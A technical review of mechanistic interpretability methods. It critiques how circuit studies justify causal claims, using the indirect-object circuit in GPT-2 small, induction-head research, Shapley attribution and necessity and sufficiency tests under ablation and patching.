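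Researchers usually support a proposed circuit with validation scores, which measure how well the circuit matches the full model on a particular test. Lin and Liu object to presenting such a score as if it established the causal claim without stating the assumptions this requires, a practice they call "validation metric substitution". In the four-head model, a researcher might propose a circuit consisting of heads A and D. With B and C silenced, this circuit produces a logit difference of 3.9 out of 4.0, a faithfulness of 97.5%. That score does not show that the circuit is missing the backup head, B, but silencing A does: the circuit's logit difference falls to 0.9, while the full model's stays at 3.4.

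Wang and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the "negative name movers", which push against the right name. The simpler circuit was more faithful. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. But when the team removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of them, from both the simpler circuit and the model, the model did much better.

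A circuit test also changes the conditions under which the circuit runs. To isolate a circuit, a researcher replaces the signals from everything outside it, so the remaining components receive inputs they would not normally get. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can cause a faithfulness score to rank the wrong circuit higher when comparing two of equal size, favouring the one that reproduces the model's behaviour less well. A better search method would not help, because the score would still rank the better circuit lower even if the search found it.

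Different analytic choices can also produce very different circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), 7,561 combinations of defensible choices produced 3,218 distinct circuits. On average, two analyses shared only about 14% of the connections found in either circuit. That is roughly 45 times the overlap expected from random selection for circuits of the median size, so the methods do detect something. But if an equally careful researcher could have published a mostly different circuit, evidence for one circuit doesn't establish that it is *the* circuit.

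*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right and that they could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

### Looking for stated assumptions

Lin and Liu first examined ten papers, chosen to cover circuit discovery, causal abstraction, probing and sparse autoencoders (small networks trained to break activations down into features, ideally one concept each). A single coder searched the main text of each paper. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers used a validation score as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so in part. The other two kept them separate, and both were written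 to show how such methods and scores can mislead.

Two people then independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. They found substitution in 19 papers when disagreements were settled in favor of the milder label, and in 26 when they were settled in favor of the harsher one. Under the milder rule, all six sparse-autoencoder papers and all three causal-abstraction papers had substitution, compared with two of the seven activation-patching papers. Lin and Liu suggest that activation-patching researchers are more careful because others have already published warnings about the method.

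The larger audit adds no evidence that papers lack a section on assumptions, because its two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. Such a section would be in the main text, so a count of 0 out of 30 was almost guaranteed. The evidence that these sections are missing therefore comes only from the ten papers that one person searched. The count may well be right, since machine learning papers seldom have such a section.

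Reading only abstracts also affects the figure of 19 to 26, because an abstract that reports a faithfulness score without room for assumptions can look like substitution even if the paper discusses them later. Agreement between the coders was also low. Cohen's kappa, which like alpha corrects for chance, was 0.43 for substitution and 0.26 for whether the authors disclosed any assumptions. When another person recoded the 30 papers, agreement with the settled labels was 0.25 and 0.08. Lin and Liu take the disagreement about disclosure as support for their view, because coders would agree easily if authors stated their assumptions clearly. Unclear statements may be part of the reason, but coders would also disagree if the rules were unclear or the abstracts too short to judge from.

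### What the audit gets wrong about the indirect-object paper

Lin and Liu use Wang and colleagues' paper on the Mary-and-John sentences as their worked example, but their description differs from the original. They write that Wang's team patched 10 attention heads. Wang and colleagues tested heads throughout the model and settled on a circuit of 26, or 28 in an earlier workshop version.

Lin and Liu make a more serious error about parallel pathways. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction in activation space can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Lin and Liu say that this raised "exactly the parallel-pathway concern" and that Wang's team "never engaged with it". Wang's team wrote the indirect-object paper in 2022, so they could not have replied to Makelov and colleagues in it, but the paper discusses parallel pathways at length.

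Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once to see whether they had missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which is how they discovered the backup heads. They then introduced a criterion called completeness. Their example was a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds just one of them will get a high faithfulness score. Researchers can expose the omission by removing the same heads from the proposed circuit and the full model and comparing the results. If the circuit is complete, the results should stay close whichever heads are removed.

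The 26-head circuit passed when the team removed heads at random or one class at a time. But a search for the most damaging sets of heads found some whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56. The paper reports this and says the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

It is therefore hard to see why Lin and Liu recorded no falsifiability test for the paper, not even a partial one. Their categories may be part of the problem, because they list completeness as a validation score that authors substitute for assumptions, but also list "circuit completeness" as an identification assumption. In the audited paper, the score directly tested the assumption and gave evidence that it was false.

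The audit is right that Wang and colleagues did not gather their assumptions in one place. For instance, they mention only in passing that they left the multi-layer perceptrons intact throughout the main experiments, and that the model can't do the task at all if every perceptron after the first layer is removed. The 26 heads therefore perform the task only when the perceptrons are running. The published abstract says that the criteria "point to remaining gaps in our understanding", but only the main text shows how large those gaps are.

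## "Is involved in" and "contributes to": whether there is an effect, and how large

An audit like Joshi and colleagues' would rarely flag "is involved in" or "contributes to", but both can express claims that an experiment could refute. To make "is involved in" testable, the writer has to say how small an effect is too small to count. "Contributes to" also implies an amount, which is hard to assign when components react to one another.

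### Why nearly every component is involved

On its weakest reading, "head H is involved in task T" is true if at least one intervention on H changes the metric, and almost any part of a transformer passes that test. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that every component adds its output to the same residual stream, so any component can influence any later one. Because the network also rescales the stream, a change in what one head writes slightly alters the weight of everything else in the sum, so an effect of exactly zero would be a coincidence. The weak reading also allows any intervention, and writing large enough numbers into an idle head will change the output.

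All four heads in the four-head model pass, even B, because silencing it after A changes the logit difference.

The claim becomes informative once the writer states a minimum effect, such as a 5% drop in the logit difference when H is silenced on these prompts. In the four-head model 5% is 0.2, so A and D, with effects of 0.6 and 0.9, are involved, and B and C are not. No threshold is correct in itself, but the researcher should choose one before seeing the results so that she can't set it just low enough to include a head she favors.

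A head can pass such a threshold simply because the network works worse with any part missing. To check for this, researchers remove the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type and measure how much worse the network performs. For a single head, they can compare its effect with those of all the other heads. In GPT-2 small, for example, the top 5% would be the seven heads with the largest effects. The minimum effect is still needed, because if most heads do almost nothing, a head can have a larger effect than nearly all of them and still account for only 1% of the behaviour.

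### Involved in this task or in every task

A head that beats the random baseline may still matter just as much for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani tested this for whole circuits in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of science exam questions.

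For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated patching effects with two fast approximations to activation patching, EAP-IG and RelP, and picked the 10% of components with the highest estimates. A task's circuit consisted of the components picked in at least half of the examples. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole perceptrons, and another from the single neurons inside the perceptrons. They then set each circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

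They compared the damage with that from a random control, a set of components from outside the circuit with the same size and the same mix of types:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{control removed}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{circuit removed}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{intact}}}$$

Despite its name, this score measures extra harm over a random set, not whether the model can still do the task. To measure specificity, they took the fall in accuracy on a task after removing its own circuit and subtracted the average fall on the same task after removing another task's circuit. With $\Delta_A^B$ for the fall on task A when task B's circuit is missing, the specificity gap is

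$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

| Parts of the circuit | Search method | Necessity | Specificity gap (percentage points) | Gap under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and perceptrons | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and perceptrons | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

When the circuits were made of attention heads and perceptrons, removing another task's circuit did about as much harm as removing the task's own. The gap between the two averaged 5.4 points with RelP, but almost all of that came from the two Gemma models, at about 13 points each. In the other three models it was close to zero. "This circuit is involved in answering science questions" would therefore be true, but these averages would support nearly the same claim about a circuit for a different task.

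The circuits were hard to tell apart because they shared so many components. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of their combined components, and many of the shared ones were perceptrons. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them perceptrons. Addition was a partial exception, since removing only the components that its circuit did not share with another task's cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

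The many perceptrons also make the necessity score of 0.56 hard to interpret. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 of the model's perceptrons, which leaves none for a control circuit with the same mix of components. The score may partly reflect how badly a language model works without its perceptrons. GPT-2 small also needs its perceptrons for the Mary-and-John task. Li and Subramani have good evidence that circuits containing most of a model's perceptrons are unspecific. Their results are weaker evidence about circuits made only of attention heads, such as the 26 heads in GPT-2 small.

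The neuron circuits were much more specific, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of a typical single example's circuit. Saying that these neurons are involved in the task therefore describes only a small part of what the method identifies on a typical prompt. A component can also be involved in a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani suggest that models may reuse general-purpose computations for many tasks, and that this could help them generalise. Readers still need the results for unrelated tasks to judge whether a component "involved in addition" has any particular connection to addition.

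### When finding no effect refutes the claim

Suppose head C's effect varies from prompt to prompt and averages 0.1, and a researcher measures it on 20 prompts. She gets an average of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.3, for a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.7. This result does not differ significantly from zero, but it does not show that C is not involved. The interval also contains 0.6, which would be 15% of the behaviour, and her experiment was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

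An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses the smallest effect that would count, say 0.2, and starts from the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large in either direction. She rejects this hypothesis if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. (The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.) With 2,000 prompts instead of 20, the standard error would fall to about 0.03 and the interval would run from 0.05 to 0.15. That would refute the claim that C is involved by the 5% standard, even though the effect would now differ significantly from zero.

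Large effects with opposite signs can average to nearly zero. If a head adds 1 to the logit difference on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half, its mean effect is zero even though it changes the logit difference on every prompt. Researchers should therefore also test the mean absolute effect.

The result also depends on which other components are active. Head B would look uninvolved in any experiment that removes one head at a time, no matter how many prompts it used. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that such methods systematically miss causes when any one of several would be enough to produce the effect.

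Li and Subramani found that the effect of removing features depended on which set they removed. In Gemma 2 2B, they removed 256 sparse autoencoder features that recurred across Mary-and-John examples, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead removed each example's own top 10% of features, a set at least four times as large, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making it more than 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

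### Direct, total and indirect effects

"Head A contributes to the answer" leaves open how much it contributes. In the four-head model, 75%, 15% and 45% are all defensible figures for A.

Silencing a head can change the output in two ways. The head's own writing disappears, and other components may change what they write in response. The total effect includes both. To measure the direct effect, the researcher silences the head but freezes every other component at its clean value. The indirect effect is the difference between them:

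$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total}(h) &= LD_{\text{clean}} - LD(h \text{ silenced, others free}) \\
\text{direct}(h) &= LD_{\text{clean}} - LD(h \text{ silenced, others frozen}) \\
\text{indirect}(h) &= \text{total}(h) - \text{direct}(h)
\end{aligned}$$

A's direct effect of 3.0 is 75% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and its total effect of 0.6 is 15%. The indirect effect is 0.6 − 3.0 = −2.4, which is negative because B compensates. When the components' effects do not simply add, other definitions of the indirect effect can give a different value.

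The names can confuse readers who know them from elsewhere. Mueller calls the change in output after activation patching the "indirect effect" of a component, even though the other components can change in response. This usage comes from mediation analysis, which treats the change of input as the cause and the component as an intermediate step between the input and the output. The effect that passes through A is therefore an indirect effect of the input, but the same 0.6 is the total effect of A. A paper that reports an indirect effect should state which cause it is measured from.

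A can also contribute to B, and B to C, without A contributing to C. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder, and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Likewise, an attention head can change a later component that affects the output without making any difference to the output.

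So requiring a minimum effect on the output can exclude parts that explain how the model builds an intermediate result. Mueller looked at a feature in Pythia 70M, a small language model, that helps continue numbered lists. In an existing circuit for the model's predictions, nothing led into this feature. Mueller then used the feature's own activation as the metric and found earlier features that detect single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. The experiment supports the claim that these earlier features contribute to the list-continuing feature, but a claim about their contribution to the prediction would need a separate measurement.

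### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The total effects of the four heads add up to only 1.6, or 40% of the behaviour, because they are not shares of it. Each effect is the loss from ablating one head while the other three are available, and B makes up for most of the loss of A.

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Applied to the four heads, it works as follows. Silence all the heads on the clean input, switch them on one at a time in random order, and note how much the logit difference rises with each. A head's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the logit difference with only the heads in set $S$ running, and $n$ is the number of heads, then

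$$\phi_h = \sum_{S \not\ni h} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{h\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

If A comes on before B, it adds 3.0 to the logit difference. If B is already on, A adds only 0.6, because B stops writing its 2.4 when A comes on. Each case covers half of the orders, so A's average is 1.8, or 45%. B adds 2.4 if it comes on before A and nothing if it comes on after, so its average is 1.2, or 30%.

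| Head | Direct effect | Total effect | Indirect effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 (75%) | 0.6 (15%) | −2.4 (−60%) | 1.8 (45%) |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 (30%) |
| C | 0.1 (2.5%) | 0.1 (2.5%) | 0 | 0.1 (2.5%) |
| D | 0.9 (22.5%) | 0.9 (22.5%) | 0 | 0.9 (22.5%) |
| Sum | 4.0 (100%) | 1.6 (40%) | −2.4 (−60%) | 4.0 (100%) |

Even the ranking depends on the measure. D ranks above A by total effect, and B ranks above D by Shapley value, although B writes nothing in the intact model.

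Shapley values always add up to the whole, and two heads that make the same difference in every combination get the same share. But they can also show that a head "contributes 30%" to an answer when it wrote nothing towards it, which would surprise most readers. The 30% reflects what B would do in runs that never happen in normal use. The number of combinations also grows from 16 for four heads to about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, which is too many to run, so researchers have to sample. In most of those combinations, much of the network is switched off, and the remaining parts receive inputs unlike any in training.

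The best measure depends on the purpose. The direct effect shows where the score came from in the actual run. The total effect is the only one of these measures that predicts the result of deleting A. The Shapley value is suited to dividing credit fairly among components that can replace one another. The claim "A contributes 45% of the logit difference" is testable only if the writer says which measure it uses.

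### Negative contributions

Some heads, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, make the right answer less likely. Suppose the four-head model had a fifth head that added −1.0 to the logit difference, lowering it to 3.0. A's direct share would rise to 100% and D's to 30%, although neither head had changed. "A contributes 100% of the score" would suggest that no other head helped. When contributions have both signs, it is clearer to report amounts than percentages, and to total the positive and negative amounts separately.

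*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026; a different Wang from the first author of the indirect-object paper) shows how much a combined figure can hide. The study examined attention heads that respond to the examples in a prompt. Each prompt showed four pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as "A if the numbers add up to more than 7", and asked for the label of a fifth pair. Two families of rules, each tested on three Pythia models, gave six settings.

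For each head, Wang calculated a normalised direct effect on pairs of prompts with the same question but different rules, then averaged the ratios. Wang called heads with a statistically significant average of at least 0.05 "writers" and those with −0.05 or less "cancellers". Wang excluded pairs with a gap of 0.5 nats or less, because dividing by a tiny gap produces very large ratios. This left between 96 and 121 of the 200 pairs in each setting, so the averages describe only prompts on which changing the rule clearly moved the model in the right direction.

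Wang then silenced the groups on 500 new prompts. In the smallest model, with one family of rules, silencing the eight writers lowered the right label's score relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and silencing the six cancellers raised it by 0.29. Silencing all 14 changed it by 0.00. A researcher who tested all 14 only as one group could have run an equivalence test correctly and still concluded that they were not involved.

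With the other family of rules, silencing both groups in the same model lowered the average score by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. The average depends on how far each prompt's score moves, while accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so these heads appear to help when measured by average score and to hurt when measured by accuracy.

Silencing the cancellers alone raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 points. But the model whose writers and cancellers balanced out started at 54.6% with only two possible answers, so it could barely do the task. A group that opposed the right label on one rule task supported correct answers when the smallest model had to name antonyms. "Negative head" therefore needs a specified task and metric as much as "contributes to" does. Wang uses the verbs "supports" and "suppresses", which at least indicate the direction of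 the effect.

### How much induction heads contribute to in-context learning

A language model can use earlier text in its prompt to predict what comes next, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, the head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

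Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked how much of in-context learning comes from these heads. They measured it as the difference between the model's loss (its prediction error) on the 50th token of a text and on the 500th. Unusually, they graded the evidence for two sizes of contribution separately:

| Claim | Small models with attention only | Small models with perceptrons | Large models |
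|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also made a separate table for each of their six arguments and left cells blank where the argument wasn't relevant. This format separates the size of the effect from the strength of the evidence, which a phrase like "probably contributes to" combines.

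The claim in the upper row of the table is minimal. Olsson and colleagues themselves argue that heads which copy repeated text must help at least where text repeats. The claim in the lower row could be wrong, and the evidence for it is weaker in larger models. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They had no ablations for their full-scale models and relied largely on timing, since induction heads formed in the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improved sharply. They warned that some other mechanism might also have formed in that stretch, and that removing one head at a time can hide its importance if another head does something similar, which is the problem with A's 15%.

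By 2025, many researchers regarded induction heads as the key mechanism for few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to compare induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. Researchers identify function-vector heads by shuffling the answers in the examples, replacing a head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measuring how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

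The 2% of heads with the highest induction scores barely overlapped with the 2% with the highest function-vector scores, and in seven models they did not overlap at all. But the top heads on one measure typically scored around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, so removing induction heads could also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks, using the removal of random heads as a baseline.

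In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way harmed few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads harmed it much more. In the smallest model, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects. On the metric that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with size. Whether "induction heads contribute to in-context learning" is true or nearly empty for a given model can therefore depend on how in-context learning is measured.

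The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them by their effect on few-shot answers but select induction heads by where they attend on random repeated tokens. This makes it less surprising that function-vector heads affect few-shot accuracy, even though Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for choosing and testing. The comparison also leaves intact the heads that score high on both measures, so neither group's result includes their effect, which may be large. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which helped introduce function vectors, reports that some, but not all, of the heads with the strongest effects behave like induction heads. "About as much as random heads" describes a comparison of accuracy curves with no stated margin, not an equivalence test.

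Some later results still find an effect of induction heads on few-shot tasks. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with up to a billion parameters, some on ordinary text alone and others with added snippets of repeated tokens. The snippets raised the heads' induction scores but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer reduced performance more than removing matched random heads. The largest relative drop was in the models trained on ordinary text alone, so a higher induction score did not mean a larger contribution. These models are in the size range where Yin and Steinhardt also found a larger effect. Sabry and Belz's ablation also did not exclude induction heads that act as function-vector heads.

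*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing one induction head from Llama 3.1 8B had little effect on the model's ability to recognise patterns from ten examples, but removing more than three effectively disabled it. Ablating heads one at a time would have missed this combined effect. The experiments also showed that removing induction heads easily breaks the model, so part of the lost ability may be due to general damage to the model.

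Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on three models of about 3 billion parameters. One was conventional, one had grown during training by copying blocks of its own layers, and one ran some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. When they removed larger shares of heads, removing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the conventional model on both measures. How much induction heads contribute therefore depends partly on how the model was built.

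The measurements at each position in the text also help explain why the two metrics disagree. With 9% of heads removed, the harm from removing function-vector heads levelled off early in the text, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing. In the conventional model, removing function-vector heads still did more harm than removing induction heads, even at late tokens. But a metric that subtracts the late loss from the early loss cancels any harm that is the same at both points, so function-vector heads score low on it.

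For larger models, the evidence now counts against the claim that induction heads produce most few-shot learning. It does not refute the claim that Olsson and colleagues graded, which was about the token-loss difference. Induction heads still affect that metric more than function-vector heads do in most of the models tested, but this does not show that they account for more than half of it.

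## Necessity and sufficiency under ablation and patching

Head A's direct effect of 3.0 and total effect of 0.6 both measure how much A affects the score. They don't show whether A is necessary, meaning the model can't do the task without it, or sufficient, meaning A can do the task without the other heads. Testing either claim requires choosing a minimum level of performance that counts as doing the task.

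If S is a set of components and τ is the lowest logit difference that counts as the behaviour, then

$$\begin{aligned}
S \text{ is necessary if}\quad & LD(S \text{ silenced}) < \tau \\
S \text{ is sufficient if}\quad & LD(\text{everything except } S \text{ silenced}) \geq \tau
\end{aligned}$$

The four-head model has a pass mark of 2.0, which gives these verdicts on the clean input:

| Set | Score with the set silenced | Necessary? | Score with only the set running | Sufficient? |
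|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | no | 3.0 | yes |
| B | 4.0 | no | 2.4 | yes |
| C | 3.9 | no | 0.1 | no |
| D | 3.1 | no | 0.9 | no |
| A and B | 1.0 | yes | 3.0 | yes |

No single head is necessary, because the score from the other three stays above 2.0 whichever one we silence. A and B are necessary as a pair, and each is sufficient alone. D writes 22.5% of the score but is neither necessary nor sufficient, so a nonzero effect is not evidence of either property.

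With a single threshold, silencing A is the same experiment as running B, C and D alone, so A is necessary exactly when the other three are insufficient. A researcher might prefer two thresholds, counting the behaviour as lost below 20% of the intact score (0.8) and as kept above 80% (3.2). The pair A and B is then neither necessary nor sufficient, because the score is 1.0 without the pair and 3.0 with only the pair.

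### Definitions without a pass mark

Most published definitions omit the mark, and they also differ in the experiment they use. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) gives one of the more careful pairs of definitions, shown here beside those of three sources from earlier sections.

| Source | S is necessary if | S is sufficient if |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | ablating S would have changed the output for a specific input | intervening on S shifts the average output |
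| Barez and colleagues, main text | removing S degrades the behaviour | S reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it carries corrupted values |
| Barez and colleagues, appendix | removing S makes the behaviour disappear | copying S's clean activations into the corrupted run makes the behaviour occur |
| Chang and Bergen | ablating S removes the behaviour | S shows the behaviour when added to a minimal subnetwork, which may be empty |
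| Heimersheim and Nanda | noising S breaks the behaviour | denoising S restores the behaviour |

Whether a component counts as necessary can depend on whether necessity means that removing it degrades the behaviour or makes it disappear. Under the first definition, A, C and D are each necessary in the four-head model, since silencing any one of them lowers the score. Under the second, even A and B together are not necessary. Barez and colleagues also define a necessity score, the share of performance lost when S is ablated. The score is 0.15 for A and 0.75 for the pair, but they set no threshold for calling a set necessary. They recommend comparing the score with that of random sets of the same size.

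Joshi and colleagues' worked example uses the weakest definition of sufficiency in the table. Under this definition, an intervention is sufficient if it produces any change, so a patch that wrecks the output would pass. Later in the example, they endorse testing with both noising and denoising, where "sufficient" means that the patch restores the behaviour, so the word has two senses within half a page.

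Chang and Bergen set a demanding standard for sufficiency, but their results show how sufficiency can still mislead. They looked for the smallest part of a language model that makes bigram predictions, which predict the next token from the current token alone. They trained a mask to set as many parameters as possible to zero, excluding the embeddings (which turn tokens into vectors and back) and the normalisation parameters. In Pythia 1B, keeping 0.17% of the parameters the mask could remove was enough for the token-by-token errors to correlate at 0.959 with those of a real bigram model.

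They conclude that these subnetworks are "both necessary and sufficient" for basic next-token predictions. But in their appendix, they specify that the subnetworks are sufficient for *bigram* predictions and necessary for next-token prediction in general, because removing them badly damages the model. These are different behaviours, and a part can be sufficient for a crude version of a task and necessary for the full version without being both for either version.

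A search for sufficient parts can succeed even where there is little to find, so showing that a part could produce a behaviour on its own doesn't show that the model uses it that way. When Chang and Bergen randomized all of Pythia 1B's weights except its trained embeddings and put no limit on the subnetwork's size, the best subnetwork reached a correlation of 0.986, against 0.987 in the trained model. They reply that in trained models the subnetworks also matter when removed and reproduce patterns in the full model's activations, which is a good reply but relies on evidence other than sufficiency.

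### AND and OR arrangements

Heimersheim and Nanda explain why noising and denoising find different components by imagining an output component with two inputs. In an AND arrangement the output needs both inputs, and in an OR arrangement either one is enough.

| Arrangement | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | breaks the behaviour | restores nothing |
| OR | breaks nothing | restores the behaviour |

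A researcher who noises components one at a time will find both inputs of an AND but miss both inputs of an OR. A researcher who denoises them one at a time will do the reverse. An AND can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR can arise when a model has redundant heads.

Their invented example of an AND is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the completion. Of these, only denoising the neuron restores it, because denoising the head or either embedding supplies only one of the two inputs required to activate the neuron.

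The neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the head's computation, because the researcher recorded it in a run where the head was working. The successful patch therefore doesn't show that the neuron is sufficient without the head. Heimersheim and Nanda say that a successful denoising experiment finds a cross-section of the circuit. All the needed information passes through this cross-section, but the components that supply it may lie outside the patched set.

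### Isolation and denoising can disagree

Barez and colleagues use one test of sufficiency in their main text and another in their appendix. The main text describes isolation, in which the circuit has to compute its own values while everything outside it carries corrupted ones. The appendix describes denoising, in which the researcher copies the circuit's clean values into the corrupted run.

Head B passes in isolation but fails under denoising. If we silence A, C and D on the clean input, B switches on and writes 2.4, which is above the pass mark. If we copy B's clean activation into the corrupted run, the score stays at 0, because B was writing nothing when we recorded it. The "Prize" neuron passes under denoising but would fail in isolation, since without the head it would never receive "Nobel".

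The two methods can also show that a component is unnecessary even though the others are insufficient without it. Noising A leaves 3.4, so A isn't necessary, but denoising B, C and D together gives only 1.0. The results differ because B can change in response to the loss of A in the noising run, but keeps its clean value of 0 in the denoising run. "Sufficient" on its own is therefore ambiguous, and a writer should add "when isolated" or "when restored".

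### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl defines necessity and sufficiency for individual cases as a pair of probabilities. Write $Y=1$ when the behaviour is present and $Y=0$ when it is absent, and let $Y_{\text{on}}$ and $Y_{\text{off}}$ be the results with the cause present and absent. Then

$$PN = P(Y_{\text{off}} = 0 \mid \text{on},\, Y = 1) \qquad PS = P(Y_{\text{on}} = 1 \mid \text{off},\, Y = 0)$$

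The probability of necessity, PN, is how often the effect would have failed to occur without the cause, among cases where both occurred. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is how often adding the cause would have produced the effect, among cases where neither occurred. For a head, PN is the share of successful prompts that fail once we ablate it, and PS could be the share of failed corrupted runs that succeed once we denoise it.

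A clinical trial can only give a range for PN. Suppose 90 of 100 patients recover on a drug, and 60 of 100 similar patients recover on a placebo. The totals would be the same whether the drug saved 30 of the treated patients and harmed none, or saved 40 and harmed 10. So between 30 and 40 of the 90 treated patients who recovered needed the drug, and a larger trial of the same kind would not narrow that range.

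Joshi and colleagues have this sort of gap in mind when they place necessity on the counterfactual rung and say that ordinary intervention results cannot establish it. The rival view, implicit in any necessity score that averages over prompts, is that ablation tests a population version of necessity and that this is enough.

Averages lose information about how an effect varies across prompts, which PN depends on. Suppose ablating a head lowers the mean logit difference from 4.0 to 3.0. If the difference falls by 1.0 on every prompt, no prompt with a score near 4.0 falls below 2.0, and PN is zero. If it falls by 4.0 on a quarter of the prompts and stays the same on the rest, PN is 25%. "The head is unnecessary on average" would be true in both cases, even though ablation causes complete failure on a quarter of the prompts in the second.

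The researcher can go beyond averages by running each prompt with and without the head and counting the answers that flip. Keeping the results for each prompt gives her what Joshi and colleagues call third-rung evidence. The count still depends on what she holds fixed. A's PN is 0 if B can change in response and 1 if she freezes the other heads at their clean values, since that leaves only 1.0. Once she has chosen what to hold fixed, she can observe PN on the tested prompts.

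PN also leaves out prompts on which the intact model fails, because nothing can be necessary for a success that didn't happen. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of its Mary-and-John prompts correctly, so a fifth would drop out. (The 99.3% from Wang and colleagues counts every prompt on which the right name merely outscored the wrong one.)

### The indirect-object circuit

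Wang and colleagues set no passing threshold either, but their three criteria for the Mary-and-John circuit test much more than whether an ablation has an effect. Let $F(C)$ be the mean logit difference when all heads outside the circuit $C$ are mean-ablated, let $M$ be the full model, and let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit without the heads in $K$.

| Criterion | Quantity | Should be |
|---|---|---|
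| Faithfulness | $\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$ | small |
| Completeness | $\lvert F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$, for every subset $K$ of $C$ | small |
| Minimality | $\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$, for each head $v$ and some $K$ | large |

Faithfulness measures sufficiency by testing a circuit in isolation. The circuit's 26 heads scored 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. They would count as sufficient at a threshold of 80% but not at 90%. The result doesn't show how well the model would do without them.

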